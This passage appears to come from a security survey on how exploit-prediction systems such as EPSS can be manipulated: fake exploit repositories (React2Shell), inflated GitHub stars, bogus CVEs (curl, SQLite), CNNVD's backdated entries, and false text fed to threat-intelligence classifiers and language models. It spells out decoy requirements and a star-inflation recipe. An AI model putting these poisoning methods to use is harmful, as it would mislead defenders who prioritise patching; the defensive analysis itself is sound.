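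*GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and Gadyatskaya, 2026) describes a way to collect data about vulnerabilities from GitHub. The software searches for each year's CVE prefix, such as "CVE-2025-". It looks for a CVE number in each repository's title, then in its short description, tags and README file, and stops when it finds one. It skips repositories that mention more than ten CVEs, because engagement with them can't be tied to a particular CVE, and the main analysis uses only repositories that mention exactly one. By February 2026 the software had collected 19,024 repositories for 7,978 CVEs. No step examines the code, and the researchers say that checking whether the exploits work was out of scope.

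The simplest model input from such a list is whether a CVE has an exploit repository, and it is informative. Of the 7,978 CVEs with a repository, 1,398 (18%) were on lists of known exploited vulnerabilities, compared with 1.4% of all CVEs. Repositories also appear quickly, with a median gap of one day between a CVE's publication and its first exploit repository in 2025, down from six in 2024.

The existence of a GitHub repository for a vulnerability can be weak evidence that exploit code is available. On 29 March 2022, someone created an empty repository for Spring4Shell, a flaw in the Java framework Spring, a day before any exploit code appeared. A yes/no feature based on whether a repository exists would have correctly signalled danger that day but wrongly indicated that exploit code was available.

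### Features computed from the code

Suciu, Nelson and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Exploitability*, built a predictor that uses the contents of proofs of concept (PoCs) to estimate whether anyone will develop a functional exploit, meaning one that achieves everything the vulnerability allows. The study doesn't cover whether attackers then use the exploit. Many PoCs only crash the vulnerable program, so a PoC doesn't prove that a functional exploit is near. However, every exploit has to trigger the flaw first, so the researchers expected the code that triggers it to contain clues about how hard the rest of the exploit will be to develop.

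They collected 48,709 PoCs for 21,849 vulnerabilities from Exploit-DB and two other databases, Bugtraq and Vulners, and processed them like this:

1. A classifier separates code from ordinary text and identifies the programming language. 58% of the PoCs turned out to be text.
2. For C, C++, Ruby, Perl and Python, a parser converts the code into a syntax tree, which represents its structure. Many PoCs are malformed, so the researchers used parsers that tolerate errors and repaired some of the code automatically. This worked for 98% of the C and C++ files and 67% of the Python files.
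3. The software measures the tree, for example its depth, the number of calls to outside functions, and the number of independent paths through the program.
4. It also records which words occur in the code. A variable named "shellcode", for instance, suggests that the author has got quite far.

A neural network then combines these features with the text of write-ups and database entries. Thirty days after disclosure, its precision was 86% at a recall of 60%. The 2015 Twitter-based detector, retrained for the same task, reached 49% precision.

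Features from PoC code alone identified half of the exploited vulnerabilities with a precision of 0.93. The worst-performing category was 53 hand-picked features from the first version of EPSS, which include whether a PoC is public but nothing about its contents. Suciu and colleagues conclude that the mere existence of a PoC is a weak signal. Most of the 53 features describe products and types of flaw, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a PoC's existence, but earlier studies had also found that published PoCs predict attacks poorly.

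The researchers tested each category of data only on vulnerabilities that had it, so the 0.93 precision applies only to vulnerabilities with a PoC. Their breakdown by programming language implies that about half of these had a functional exploit, compared with 31% of all the vulnerabilities in the study. For PoCs in Ruby the share was 92%, because many of the Ruby files came from Metasploit, which the researchers also used as evidence that a functional exploit existed. Some of the precision therefore probably comes from recognising finished exploits, which is easier than predicting them. Precision also dropped sharply when the classifier had to find more than half of the exploited vulnerabilities.

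### What a forger would have to produce

Nobody has published an attack on a predictor that analyses exploit code, and Suciu and colleagues put adversarial inputs outside the scope of their study. So the table below is inferred from how the features work.

| What the predictor checks | What a decoy needs | Main obstacle for the forger |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a repository exists | A repository with the right CVE number in its title | Almost none |
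| Whether a classifier accepts it as exploit code | Files that look like an exploit to the classifier | Guessing what the classifier accepts |
| How many users are interested | Accounts that star or copy the repository | Getting accounts that the platform won't remove |
| Structure and vocabulary of the code | Code that resembles PoCs for vulnerabilities that later had functional exploits | Knowing which features raise the score |
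| Whether the code works against a vulnerable system | A working exploit | Having to build a real exploit |

Features computed from exploit code are harder to fake than a yes/no flag, but the difference is smaller than the precision figures suggest because the 2021 predictor never ran any code. Its parsers had to accept broken programs because many genuine PoCs are broken, so they would also accept a forger's broken program. The forger needs code that looks right, which he could adapt from an exploit for a similar flaw.

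An attacker could also exploit the way the predictor combines several PoCs for one vulnerability. It pools the words from all of them, so he can add words but not remove any, as with tweets. But it measures complexity using only the longest PoC in each of the four main language groups, so a long fake in Python would replace the values from a shorter, genuine one. He would need a copy of the model to find out which way this would move the score. The researchers point out that a complex PoC can mean either that the flaw is hard to exploit or that the PoC's author has already done much of the work.

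EPSS's place in the table is unclear because Empirical Security hasn't said how much of the code the classifier behind the fifth version examines or whether it checks that exploits work. The obvious way to try to fool the classifier is with code that only looks like an exploit, which language models can produce with very little effort.

### The React2Shell repositories

On 3 December 2025 the developers of React, a popular JavaScript library for building websites, disclosed CVE-2025-55182, a flaw that let attackers run code on some servers without logging in. Lachlan Davidson, who had reported the flaw, called it React2Shell. Davidson (2025) writes in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* that the first real public exploit began to circulate about 30 hours after disclosure.

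Other people had filled the gap by then. *React2Shell Exploits on GitHub*, by Baines of VulnCheck, describes the first wave as "almost entirely useless AI-generated exploits". VulnCheck reviews public exploit code by hand and sells the results. By noon on 10 December it had approved 128 GitHub exploits for React2Shell and blocked 127.

VulnCheck benefits if people believe that exploit code on GitHub needs sorting, and nobody has checked its verdicts independently. The 127 also include anything broken, misleading or otherwise unusable, and Baines doesn't say how many of them a language model wrote. But the scale is plausible, because Trend Micro, a security company, separately found nearly 145 public exploits "of various quality".

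By 4:30 p.m. Eastern time (21:30 UTC) on 4 December, Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) had confirmed that an exploit by a researcher called maple3142 worked. Nearly twelve hours earlier, at 09:52 UTC, GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, had logged a "published-proof-of-concept" for the flaw, but the repository in question described itself as a scanner and protection suite. On 8 December, another GCVE (2025) record gave the same label to a script that only looks for vulnerable versions in a user's own projects.

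Both labels came from a Telegram channel that posts automatic alerts about new GitHub repositories. The tools may have been legitimate, but a predictor that accepted the labels without checking them would have counted two defensive tools as exploit code.

maple3142 published the working exploit as a gist, a short piece of code that GitHub hosts separately from repositories. The search that Akhoundali and colleagues describe covers only repositories. It would have picked up much of the junk and missed the code that mattered until people copied it into repositories of their own.

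The junk repositories wasted defenders' time and probably led to some bad decisions. Baines writes that a few repositories get attention while the rest disappear, and that useful ideas, such as new ways of hiding malicious code in memory, were hard to find among the junk. Trend Micro published its analysis partly to correct misconceptions that could lead to ineffective defences. A team that tested its servers with a broken exploit might also have concluded that they were safe, although none of these sources documents such a case. Some repositories were themselves dangerous. Hackread's *GitHub Scanner for React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182) Turns Out to Be Malware* reports that one supposed scanner was built to download malware to its user's computer.

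None of these sources measured how the repositories affected predictions. The effect was probably small, because React2Shell was dangerous. CISA added it to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on the morning of 5 December, less than a day after the working exploit appeared. A feature that records whether exploit code exists would have turned on a day too early, and the other 126 worthless repositories would not have changed it. Similar repositories for a harmless flaw would make the feature record exploit code that doesn't exist. Few people would check, since reviewers concentrate on vulnerabilities that are already famous.

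Akhoundali and colleagues found only 1% noise when one of them reviewed 200 repositories by hand, but they counted a repository as valid if it was really about the CVE, even if it contained no functional code or the code was suspicious. The 1% consists of two repositories that gave the wrong CVE number by mistake. The review therefore shows that repositories are usually about the vulnerability they name, but not how many of them work.

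### Counting users instead of repositories

Akhoundali and colleagues propose the GitHub Popularity Metric (GPM) to measure interest in a vulnerability. It counts the different users who have created, starred (marked as a favourite) or forked (made their own copy of) a repository about a CVE. The researchers got the best balance of precision and recall when they flagged CVEs with at least 12 users.

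| | CVEs | Known to be exploited | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one repository | 7,978 | 1,398 | 18% |
| At least 12 users | 2,012 | 873 | 43% |

The popularity of a GitHub repository is a better signal than its existence, but it can't help with most vulnerabilities because only about 2.5% of CVEs have a repository.

The metric counts each user only once per CVE, so one person can't inflate it by starring twenty repositories about the same flaw. But the same accounts can be used again for other CVEs. To lower the precision from 43% to 30%, an attacker would have to push about 900 more harmless CVEs over the 12-user threshold. He wouldn't need to write any repositories, since more than 5,000 CVEs that aren't known to be exploited already have one but fall short of the threshold. Eleven accounts that each star about 900 repositories would be enough, because each repository's creator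 counts as the twelfth user. GitHub might notice eleven accounts starring the same 900 obscure repositories, but the metric would still count their stars.

Akhoundali and colleagues warn that malicious actors could use fake stars to make unimportant CVEs look popular and waste defenders' time. They suggest GitHub could check the age and activity of accounts.

Since its fifth version, EPSS has used a modified form of the metric that is easier to inflate. EPSS counts all stars, forks and watches (subscriptions to a repository's updates) without checking whether they come from different users, so one account can add three to a repository's count. If EPSS adds up the counts for all repositories about a CVE, which the paper doesn't specify, an account that does this for 20 repositories adds 60, whereas the original metric would have counted the account once. The classifier may exclude some decoys,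 but it doesn't guard against fake stars on genuine exploit code for a flaw that nobody attacks.

Fake stars already exist in large numbers. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) show a repository with 111 stars, about nine times the GPM threshold, and suspect that at least 109 of them are fake. The repository posed as a blockchain application and stole cryptocurrency, so it isn't evidence that anyone has faked the popularity of a CVE. The estimated total varies between versions of the paper, and the version Akhoundali and colleagues cite has 4.5 million in its title.

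According to Akhoundali and colleagues, fake stars have a limited long-term effect because GitHub works to remove them. That is less reassuring for a score that looks only 30 days ahead, since an attacker needs the stars to last only until a security team finishes its next round of repairs. Fake stars have also become harder to check, because GitHub stopped showing which users had starred a repository while the researchers were finishing their paper. People outside GitHub can no longer count unique users for new data, and it is harder for them to spot groups of accounts that star the same repositories.

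### GitHub removes an exploit

In March 2021 attackers were breaking into Microsoft Exchange email servers through a group of flaws, the best known of which is ProxyLogon. Microsoft had released patches on 2 March. Dark Reading reported that at least ten advanced hacking groups were using the flaws when Nguyen Jang, a security researcher, published exploit code on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. GitHub took it down within hours. A GitHub spokesperson told Motherboard (*Researcher Publishes Code to Exploit Microsoft Exchange Vulnerabilities on GitHub*) that the company had disabled the code "following reports" that it targeted a recently disclosed flaw under active attack.

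Reports disagree about whether the code GitHub removed worked. Dark Reading called it the first fully functional exploit code for the flaws. The Register described a 169-line Python file that fell short of a functioning exploit. Malwarebytes' *ProxyLogon PoC becomes a game of whack a mole* (2021) quotes Jang as saying that the code would crash with many errors and that he had posted it to troll readers. Even so, it apparently needed only slight changes to work. A yes/no feature would count this broken program, which was still a real step towards an attack, the same as any other exploit.

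The signal that exploit code existed remained after the code was removed from GitHub. Vumetric's *Microsoft's GitHub under fire after disappearing proof-of-concept exploit for critical Microsoft Exchange* (2021) notes that copies stayed available on other sites, such as GitLab, and that Jang had also published a write-up in Vietnamese. Malwarebytes describes other researchers trying to publish their own exploits. A yes/no feature for public exploit code stays on as long as one repository survives. No published record shows what happened to any predictor's score, but the removal can't have mattered much for a flaw that was already in the news.

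Tenable's *GitHub’s Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* argues that the removal hurt defenders, who couldn't analyse the code, while attackers carried on. Removing a public exploit also takes an input away from predictors that rely on it, without affecting attackers who already have a copy.

After criticism from security researchers, GitHub changed its policy to allow exploit code that also has legitimate uses, though it may remove code when people use GitHub to deliver attacks. This makes it harder to get a genuine PoC taken down with a false report, one of the few ways an outsider could delete someone else's signal. Such a takedown is still possible in principle, but there is no known case of anyone using one to lower a score.

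Repositories often disappear for other reasons. When Akhoundali and colleagues reviewed their sample, 7 of 198 repositories were already gone, 5 of them along with their owners' accounts, possibly because the code was malicious. A predictor would lose these repositories unless it kept its own copies.

### Random loss and deliberate loss

Suciu and colleagues hid varying fractions of the PoCs from their predictor at test time to see how it handled missing code. They found that it still performed well because it could use write-ups and other material instead, and they take this as evidence that it is robust to missing exploits.

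The test covered all 103,137 vulnerabilities in their data, but only 21,849 (21%) had a PoC. Hiding PoCs can't change the scores of the other 79%, so overall performance was bound to be fairly stable. The result is still useful to anyone worried about gaps in data collection. An archive that goes offline for a week, or a scraper that misses some files, wouldn't severely reduce the predictor's overall performance.

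Deliberate loss differs because the attacker chooses what goes missing. The researchers don't say how they selected the PoCs to hide, but they presumably did it at random. If each PoC has a 30% chance of disappearing, a vulnerability with three PoCs loses all of them in fewer than 3% of cases, while a vulnerability with one loses it in 30%. Someone who finds a flaw, writes the only exploit and keeps it private leaves no public code at all, and may well keep his technical notes private too. In the simulation, the write-ups were still available to compensate for the missing code.

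In the same study, 79% of items published after the day of disclosure barely changed a vulnerability's score, and the remaining 21% caused most of the movement. CVE-2019-0604, a flaw in Microsoft SharePoint, scored 0.03 until a detailed write-up 87 days after disclosure raised it to 0.22. Another on day 352 raised it to 0.78. Losing items at random would usually have little effect on a score. But if someone had persuaded the writers not to publish those two write-ups, the SharePoint flaw's score would presumably have stayed near 0.03, and the predictor's average performance would have looked the same.

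Suciu and colleagues also removed evidence selectively from the training labels. They retrained the predictor as if nobody had ever developed an exploit for one particular type of flaw, and repeated this for several types. This made 14% of the "not exploited" labels wrong both for cross-site scripting, which lets attackers run their own scripts in other people's browsers, and for errors in handling memory. Although the share of wrong labels was the same, precision at a recall of 0.8 fell from 0.83 to 0.58 for cross-site scripting and only to 0.78 for memory errors. The researchers could repair most of the damage with a modified training method, but they had to know which type of flaw was affected, so an owner who doesn't know what an attacker has suppressed can't use it.

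This experiment removed labels rather than code, so it doesn't measure how well the predictor would handle suppressed PoCs. It does show that the fraction of data missing is a poor guide to the damage. The Log4Shell episode, in which EPSS stopped detecting a single Metasploit module, suggests the same for a service in daily use.

A better test would take each exploited vulnerability that the predictor catches and remove the item that contributes most to its score, then everything else by the same author. It would count how many vulnerabilities fall below the cut-off after each removal. Researchers outside the original team would have to rebuild the predictor to run this test. Akhoundali and colleagues report that the predictor's website is offline, that its code and data aren't public, and that they got no reply when they asked for them.

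## Vulnerability databases: altered dates, bogus entries and editable references

An attacker who can't remove someone's exploit code might try to change the vulnerability's database entry instead. The Maryland group assumed in its simulations that attackers couldn't do this. That is only partly true, because although outsiders can't overwrite an entry themselves, they supply much of what goes into the entries, and the organisation that runs a database can rewrite anything in it.

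### Who writes each field

CVE records come from several hundred CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), organisations that may assign CVE identifiers. Many are vendors that cover their own products. MITRE is also a CNA, and anyone can request an identifier from it through a public web form. Coopersmith (2026), in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*, writes that MITRE and most other CNAs that cover other people's code work on the "honor system". They trust requesters to have checked the facts, because they often lack the money or the software to check.

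The requester drafts the CVE description and can activate EPSS's features for phrases such as "remote attackers" and "code execution" by including those phrases, as long as the CNA keeps the wording.

The requester also supplies the first links, and NVD staff may add more and tag them, for example as a patch or an exploit. The database stores only the address of each linked page, so the page's owner can still rewrite it. Such edits don't affect a count of links, such as the one in EPSS, but they do change the input to a predictor that uses the pages' contents.

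Severity scores used to come mostly from NVD staff. NIST, the US standards agency that runs NVD, cut back on this scoring on 15 April 2026, after CVE submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025. According to The Hacker News (2026), it now prioritises vulnerabilities that are in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, in software that the federal government uses, or in software that an executive order defines as critical. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that NIST also no longer routinely scores a CVE if the CNA has already done so. A vendor that is the CNA for its own products can therefore often decide how severe its flaws look.

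The database operator sets the publication date, from which EPSS calculates a vulnerability's age. A requester can influence that date only by choosing when to apply.

### The dates in China's database

In the best-documented case of altered entries, the database's own operator changed them. China's national vulnerability database, CNNVD, has the same address, floor and phone number as an office of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), the country's main civilian intelligence agency. The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future pointed this out in November 2017 in *China’s Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications* and argued that the ministry probably delayed some entries so that hackers could use the flaws for longer.

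The company compared the publication dates of 17,940 vulnerabilities that appeared in both CNNVD and NVD over two years. CNNVD was usually faster, publishing 13 days after disclosure on average, compared with 33 for NVD. But in 268 cases (1.5%), NVD took no more than six days and CNNVD took more than 28. One was CVE-2017-0199, a Microsoft Office flaw that CNNVD published 57 days after disclosure. During that time, a suspected Chinese state group was using it against financial analysts. The longest delay, 236 days, was for a backdoor in Android phones that sent users' text messages to servers in China.

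These examples are suggestive, but the statistics are weaker than Recorded Future makes them sound. High-severity vulnerabilities made up 43% of the outliers, compared with about a third of all vulnerabilities. The difference is partly due to how the company defined an outlier, which selects for vulnerabilities that NVD published quickly. NVD publishes severe vulnerabilities faster, so such a sample will contain more of them even if CNNVD's delays are random.

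Recorded Future also looked at 32 vulnerabilities exploited by malware linked to Chinese state groups. NVD was first to publish 31 of them. The company calculated that this was almost impossible by chance, given that CNNVD is first in 43% of all cases. However, it also reports a better comparison, with 13 vulnerabilities exploited by the Equation Group, which researchers associate with the US National Security Agency. NVD was first for 11 of those. If NVD's underlying rate were the same for both sets of vulnerabilities, a gap at least this large in this direction would occur about one time in five. CNNVD also published 30 of the 32 within six days of disclosure, so most of its entries weren't late.

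The delay may not have been specific to the Office flaw either. CNNVD also took 57 days to publish three other medium- or high-severity flaws from the same large batch of Microsoft patches, but 36 days to publish two low-severity ones. Recorded Future found the same pattern in batches from Cisco and Linux, which fits a review of serious flaws by the ministry. It would also fit a slower process for serious flaws with no intelligence purpose, although the company found no extra detail in the late entries that might explain the time.

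### Backdating after publication

Three months after the first report, Recorded Future looked up the outliers again. It describes the result in *China Altered Public Vulnerability Data to Conceal MSS Influence*. CNNVD had changed the publication dates of 267 of the 268, by 57 days on average, so that they roughly matched or preceded NVD's. The entry for the Office flaw, which had shown 7 June 2017 in a screenshot from October, now showed 13 April. The company then applied its definition to vulnerabilities published between mid-September and mid-November 2017 and found 75 new outliers, of which CNNVD had backdated 72. (SC Media's *Chinese Ministry of State Security caught manipulating critical CVE data* has 71 of 74.)

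This is very unlikely to have been an accident. Recorded Future hadn't published the full list of outliers, so CNNVD's staff must have worked out which entries met the definition and changed those.

The motive is less certain. CNNVD might have redefined the field to record when a vulnerability became public, but this should have changed ordinary entries too. Recorded Future found no changes among the ordinary entries it checked, though it doesn't say how many that was. Staff might also have wanted to hide embarrassing delays, whatever their cause. Recorded Future overlooks this possibility when it writes that there is "no other logical explanation" than an attempt to hide the ministry's review.

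Neither report includes a reply from CNNVD. Priscilla Moriuchi, a co-author of the second report, told eWeek that China "does not talk about their vulnerability evaluation process", as Lemos reported.

### What a model would learn from altered dates

Nobody has shown that the backdating misled a predictor, and EPSS's published feature list doesn't include CNNVD. But we can work out how the backdating would affect a model that used the lag between the two databases.

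Suppose the model has a feature that is on when CNNVD published more than 28 days after a fast NVD entry. Before the changes, it would have been on for 268 of the 17,940 vulnerabilities. If attackers had exploited 20% of those 268 (an invented figure), compared with 6% of all vulnerabilities, the model would learn to associate a long lag with exploitation. After the changes, the feature is on for only one vulnerability. That isn't enough to learn from, so a model retrained on newly downloaded data would ignore the lag.

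Backdating would do less to an already trained model. If CNNVD holds back V, anyone can see on day 29 that V is missing, and CNNVD can't backdate an entry it hasn't published. Once it publishes V, it can hide the lag, but by then the delay has probably served its purpose. Backdating therefore works mainly as poisoning, by removing a pattern from the training data.

False dates also distort tests of a model. To find out what a model would have predicted on 15 May 2017, the owner gives it only the data that existed on that day. If the owner relied on CNNVD's altered dates, the data would include an entry for the Office flaw that didn't appear until June, and the model might seem to give earlier warnings than it could have given. Recorded Future pointed out that an investigator could similarly be misled into concluding that a company breached in May had ignored a warning from April.

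An owner who stores a dated copy of the data every day avoids both problems. Recorded Future noticed the changes only because it had kept its own records.

### The curl bug that became a critical vulnerability

Outsiders can't alter a database's dates as CNNVD did, but they can create entries. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, described one such entry in *CVE-2020-19909 is everything that is wrong with CVEs* (2023) on his blog, daniel.haxx.se.

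In July 2019 Jason Lee reported a bug in the option that sets how many seconds curl waits before it retries a failed transfer. The program multiplies the number by 1,000 to get milliseconds, which overflows if the number is large enough. On a 64-bit machine, a delay of 18,446,744,073,709,552 seconds is 2⁶⁴ + 384 milliseconds, so curl waits 384 milliseconds instead of about 585 million years. The bug occurs only if someone types such a large delay into their own command. Stenberg told Lee that it wasn't a security problem, and curl released a fix that September.

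On 25 August 2023, a user told the curl project that a CVE for the bug had just appeared. Nobody there knew who had requested it. CVE numbers normally contain the year of the request, so someone had probably reserved this one in 2020. Its one-sentence description named the file, the version and the retry delay. NVD rated the bug 9.8 out of 10, and other sites copied the rating.

When Stenberg complained about the rating, NVD's staff explained in an email, which he quotes in *Bogus CVE follow-ups* (2023), that their policy is to assume the worst case if information is missing or unclear. A requester could therefore get a higher severity rating by giving fewer details, which would help someone create a decoy.

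NVD then lowered the score to 3.3, changing five of the eight components of the severity vector. The attack was now rated as local instead of over a network, and as requiring an account. The effects on confidentiality and integrity went from high to none, and the effect on availability went from high to low. A predictor that uses these components would have received very different inputs, although nothing about curl had changed.

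NVD's staff based the new rating on Reddit discussions in which, as far as Stenberg knows, no curl developer took part. The commenters were right that the bug was harmless. But someone trying to play down a dangerous flaw could post plausible arguments on Reddit too, and nobody has tested how often NVD's staff would accept them. The staff have less reason to look at such arguments now, because NIST re-analyses a modified CVE only if the change materially affects its data.

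NVD also added Stenberg's blog post to the entry's links. An objection to a CVE can therefore increase its number of references, an EPSS feature that usually signals danger. Nobody has published this CVE's EPSS scores from before and after the dispute.

MITRE refused to withdraw the CVE, saying that the overflow was a valid weakness that could cause a denial of service. Stenberg had heard that the only effective protection was for curl to become a CNA, so he began the process. A CNA can ask others to consult it about its own products, which reduces bogus entries. A commenter on his blog pointed out that this also gives vendors more power to keep genuine entries out.

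### The invented SQLite vulnerabilities of 2026

The curl entry described a real bug, but on 27 July 2026, CVE records appeared for several nonexistent vulnerabilities in SQLite, a widely used database program. The records linked to advisories in a new GitHub repository. Berger (2026), in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, checked six of the CVEs for the security company JFrog by comparing the claims with SQLite's source code and running the supplied PoCs against the affected versions.

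Two advisories attributed flaws to functions that SQLite didn't add until later. Another cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that has 2,706 lines. None of the PoCs caused a crash, and some weren't valid input. The repository held 55 advisories, including some for an image library and an audio decoder, and Berger judged 54 to be fabricated. He also cites a tool that classified the text as AI-generated, but such tools are unreliable, and the missing code is much better evidence.

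The false entries spread quickly. NCSC-NL's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026), a Dutch government record of one of them, has a log of the changes:

| Time after the record was created | Change |
|---|---|
| 23 hours | First severity rating |
| 24 hours | First EPSS score |
| 33 hours | 21 affected products linked, mostly from Red Hat, a Linux vendor |

NVD's page gave this CVE a severity of 9.8. Red Hat first rated it 10, then 7.6. Some people noticed the problem early. On 28 July, a Fedora Linux packager closed a report about two of the other SQLite CVEs within five hours, calling them "completely bogus" (Nair (2026), *CVE-2026-51298 sqlite*). The next day, SQLite's lead developer, Hipp (2026), warned users in *Fake CVEs against SQLite*. He says MITRE never contacted the project.

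MITRE withdrew the whole batch on 31 July, four days after publication. About ten hours later, data from the Linux vendor SUSE still listed one of the CVEs as "important", as CIRCL's *CVE-2026-51297 (GCVE-0-2026-51297)* (2026) shows. Red Hat now states, for instance in *CVE-2026-51300*, that the flaws don't affect its products.

This batch is also an accidental test of how EPSS scores bogus entries. CVE-2026-51297, described as allowing code execution and rated 8.8 for severity, had an EPSS score of 0.34% (27th percentile) on the day MITRE withdrew it. Two others, described as possibly allowing code execution, scored about 0.31% (23rd percentile) and 0.27% (19th), according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-51291* and *CVE-2026-51292*. These percentiles aren't comparable with those in Ikar's test, which involved an older version of EPSS. Sorting by severity would have given a team six urgent tasks, while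 a 10% EPSS cut-off would have given it none.

Three scores without a comparison group don't prove much, since a genuine new SQLite flaw might also have scored low. EPSS might react more strongly to a bogus entry backed by fake repositories and news reports. But these entries scored low despite their alarming descriptions and severity ratings.

Bogus entries could also poison a model. Nobody can exploit a flaw that doesn't exist, so a bogus CVE that nobody withdraws enters the training data with an alarming description and the correct label "not exploited". StingRay used tweets in a similar way, but bogus CVEs affect the database features that were assumed safe in the simulations. The 54 fabricated advisories amount to about 0.02% of the CVEs that EPSS scores, so they would hardly affect features based on general phrases. They could have more effect on a feature that covers a single vendor.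 Suppose a vendor has 40 CVEs, four of them exploited. Forty convincing fakes would cut the exploited share from 10% to 5%, and the retrained model might rate the vendor's next genuine flaw lower. This is an inference that no experiment has tested.

### Carelessness, self-promotion and bad faith

None of the documented bogus entries seems to have been meant to mislead a predictor. The cases differ in who was at fault and why.

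In October 2025, VulDB, a vulnerability database that is also a CNA, assigned three CVEs to dnsmasq, a small network server. The supposed exploit required the attacker to replace the server's configuration file, but Coopersmith pointed out on the oss-sec mailing list that anyone who can do that can already change how the server behaves. VulDB also rated the severity of the CVEs in four versions of CVSS, which Alexander, in *Questionable CVE's reported against dnsmasq*, took as a sign that VulDB lacked a proper process or expertise. VulDB withdrew the CVEs about ten days after publication, according to Manion (2025) in the same discussion. Both the reporter and the CNA seem to have been careless.

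Other reporters seem to want recognition. *Vibe Security Researchers* (2026), by the developer of the colour-management library Little CMS, describes people who point an AI agent at popular projects and publish dramatic reports to collect credit. His example, CVE-2026-41254, was a real bug that let a malicious file make the program read a few bytes too many. He says it was impossible to exploit and the project had fixed it before anyone filed the CVE. Bagnall (2025), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, says the project spent hours disproving one claim. A search for its CVE number found only the claimant's LinkedIn profile.

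The SQLite batch is harder to classify. Someone requested dozens of identifiers for flaws with invented patches and PoCs that didn't work. Berger found that the content was fabricated, but the requester could have either known that or trusted a language model and checked nothing. The curl entry could have come from someone who went through old bug reports and requested CVEs in bulk. PostgreSQL got a similar entry at almost the same time, which makes a deliberate attack on curl unlikely.

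The motive behind these entries matters less to a predictor's owner than the fact that they were accepted. A deliberate forger could be more careful than the SQLite requester, for example by citing functions that exist.

### Editing GitHub's advisories

The GitHub Advisory Database is more open to edits than NVD. GitHub began accepting outside contributions in February 2022, and anyone can propose a change to any detail of an advisory. Submitting a form with a reason for the change creates a public pull request (a proposed change that others can inspect). GitHub's curators review it, and if the advisory came from a project on GitHub, GitHub also notifies the original publisher, who may comment.

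According to GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026), curators identify the affected package, compare the version numbers with the project's releases, look for duplicates and check the severity before they mark an advisory as reviewed. This should catch crude forgeries, but catching a subtle change, such as a slightly lower severity with a plausible reason, depends on the curator's judgement. GitHub also displays unreviewed advisories, which nobody has validated, so a predictor that collects both kinds is less protected by these checks.

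The reviewers are also overloaded. They made more than 6,000 decisions a month from March to May 2026, and since mid-April a meaningful share of advisories has taken several weeks. GitHub attributes this to growth in reporting and says the quality of requests for CVE numbers hasn't clearly declined. But anyone who submits many plausible reports lengthens the queue for genuine ones, which can delay new alerts to developers even if the reports have no effect on a model. There is no evidence that anyone has flooded the queue to cause such delays.

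An edit to a GitHub advisory doesn't automatically reach EPSS, whose published feature list doesn't include GitHub's advisory database. It could still reach EPSS indirectly, because GitHub is a CNA and writes the CVE records for many projects. Discussions in the advisory repository can also affect a CVE itself. For example, the withdrawn record in CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-30916* (2026) refers readers to a pull request there. The stated reason for the withdrawal was that the behaviour fell outside what the project considers a security threat. The record doesn't show who requested the withdrawal, and nothing suggests that it was wrong. A false withdrawal would be the most effective way to suppress a vulnerability through a database, because it would remove the whole vulnerability from view.

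### How hard each field is to change

The Maryland group's assumption holds fairly well for an outsider who wants to make an existing entry look harmless. The lead developer of curl had a valid argument and campaigned publicly, but he only got one severity score lowered and couldn't get the entry withdrawn. The assumption fails for someone who wants to create an alarming entry, which takes only a web form and some plausible text. It also fails for vendors and database operators, who can write some or all of the fields themselves.

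| Field | Difficulty for an outsider | Who can change it easily | Visibility of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Low for a new entry, high for an existing one | The CNA that assigned the CVE | High: the CVE list has a public change history on GitHub |
| List of references | Low for a new entry; otherwise, publish something that database staff choose to cite | The CNA and NVD staff | High for an added link |
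| Content of a linked page | None for the page's owner | The page's owner | Low, unless someone kept a copy |
| Severity | Low for a new entry, especially with few details; moderate to high for an existing one | NVD staff, and vendors that are CNAs | High for a change, low for a rating that was wrong from the start |
| Publication date | Very high | The database operator | High in the CVE list; in CNNVD, only people with older copies could notice |
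| GitHub advisory | Moderate: a curator has to accept the edit | GitHub's curators | High: the proposal and its reason are public |

The visibility of a change helps only if someone checks it. SQLite, curl and dnsmasq have attentive developers who complained within days, but a bogus entry for abandoned software might never be challenged. Nobody has counted how many such entries a predictor has already been trained on.

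## Machine-generated text against automated threat-intelligence systems

The invented SQLite advisories spread because databases passed on unchecked text. Threat-intelligence systems face the same problem when they use trained classifiers or language models to turn ordinary posts, blogs and reports into alerts and structured facts. Some vulnerability ratings also come from models that read text. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026) mentions VLAI, a language model trained on more than 600,000 vulnerabilities to predict severity.

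Two research groups have tested how threat-intelligence systems handle false text from language models, but neither tested an exploit predictor. The systems they tested decide whether a text is about security or extract facts from it.

### How a post becomes an alert

*False Alarms, Real Damage* (Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira, 2025) combines the common parts of published systems into one model pipeline. Suppose someone posts that attackers are using V, the flaw in a file-transfer server, to steal data.

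1. Software collects the post. Some systems follow only a list of trusted sources, while others search the web and social media for keywords.
2. A classifier decides whether the post is about security, and discards it if not.
3. Other models pick out names, such as the product and the attackers, and the relations between them ("group A uses V").
4. An analyst sees the alert on a dashboard and confirms or rejects it.
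5. The system ranks the threat and passes it to other tools. Confirmed alerts may also become training data for the classifier.

If the system accepts unknown sources, an attacker can feed it false text by posting it publicly. Text that passes the classifier takes up an analyst's time, and if the analyst confirms it, it becomes training data for the classifier. Accepting only trusted sources would prevent much of this but lose early warnings. Shafee and colleagues cite research that found security-relevant tweets about vulnerabilities up to 148 days before the NVD published them.

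Step 3 can fail without an attacker. According to *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025), real reports often mention other groups and older attacks, and language models mistake these for the subject of the report. An attacker might therefore be able to mislead a model with a report that contains only true statements.

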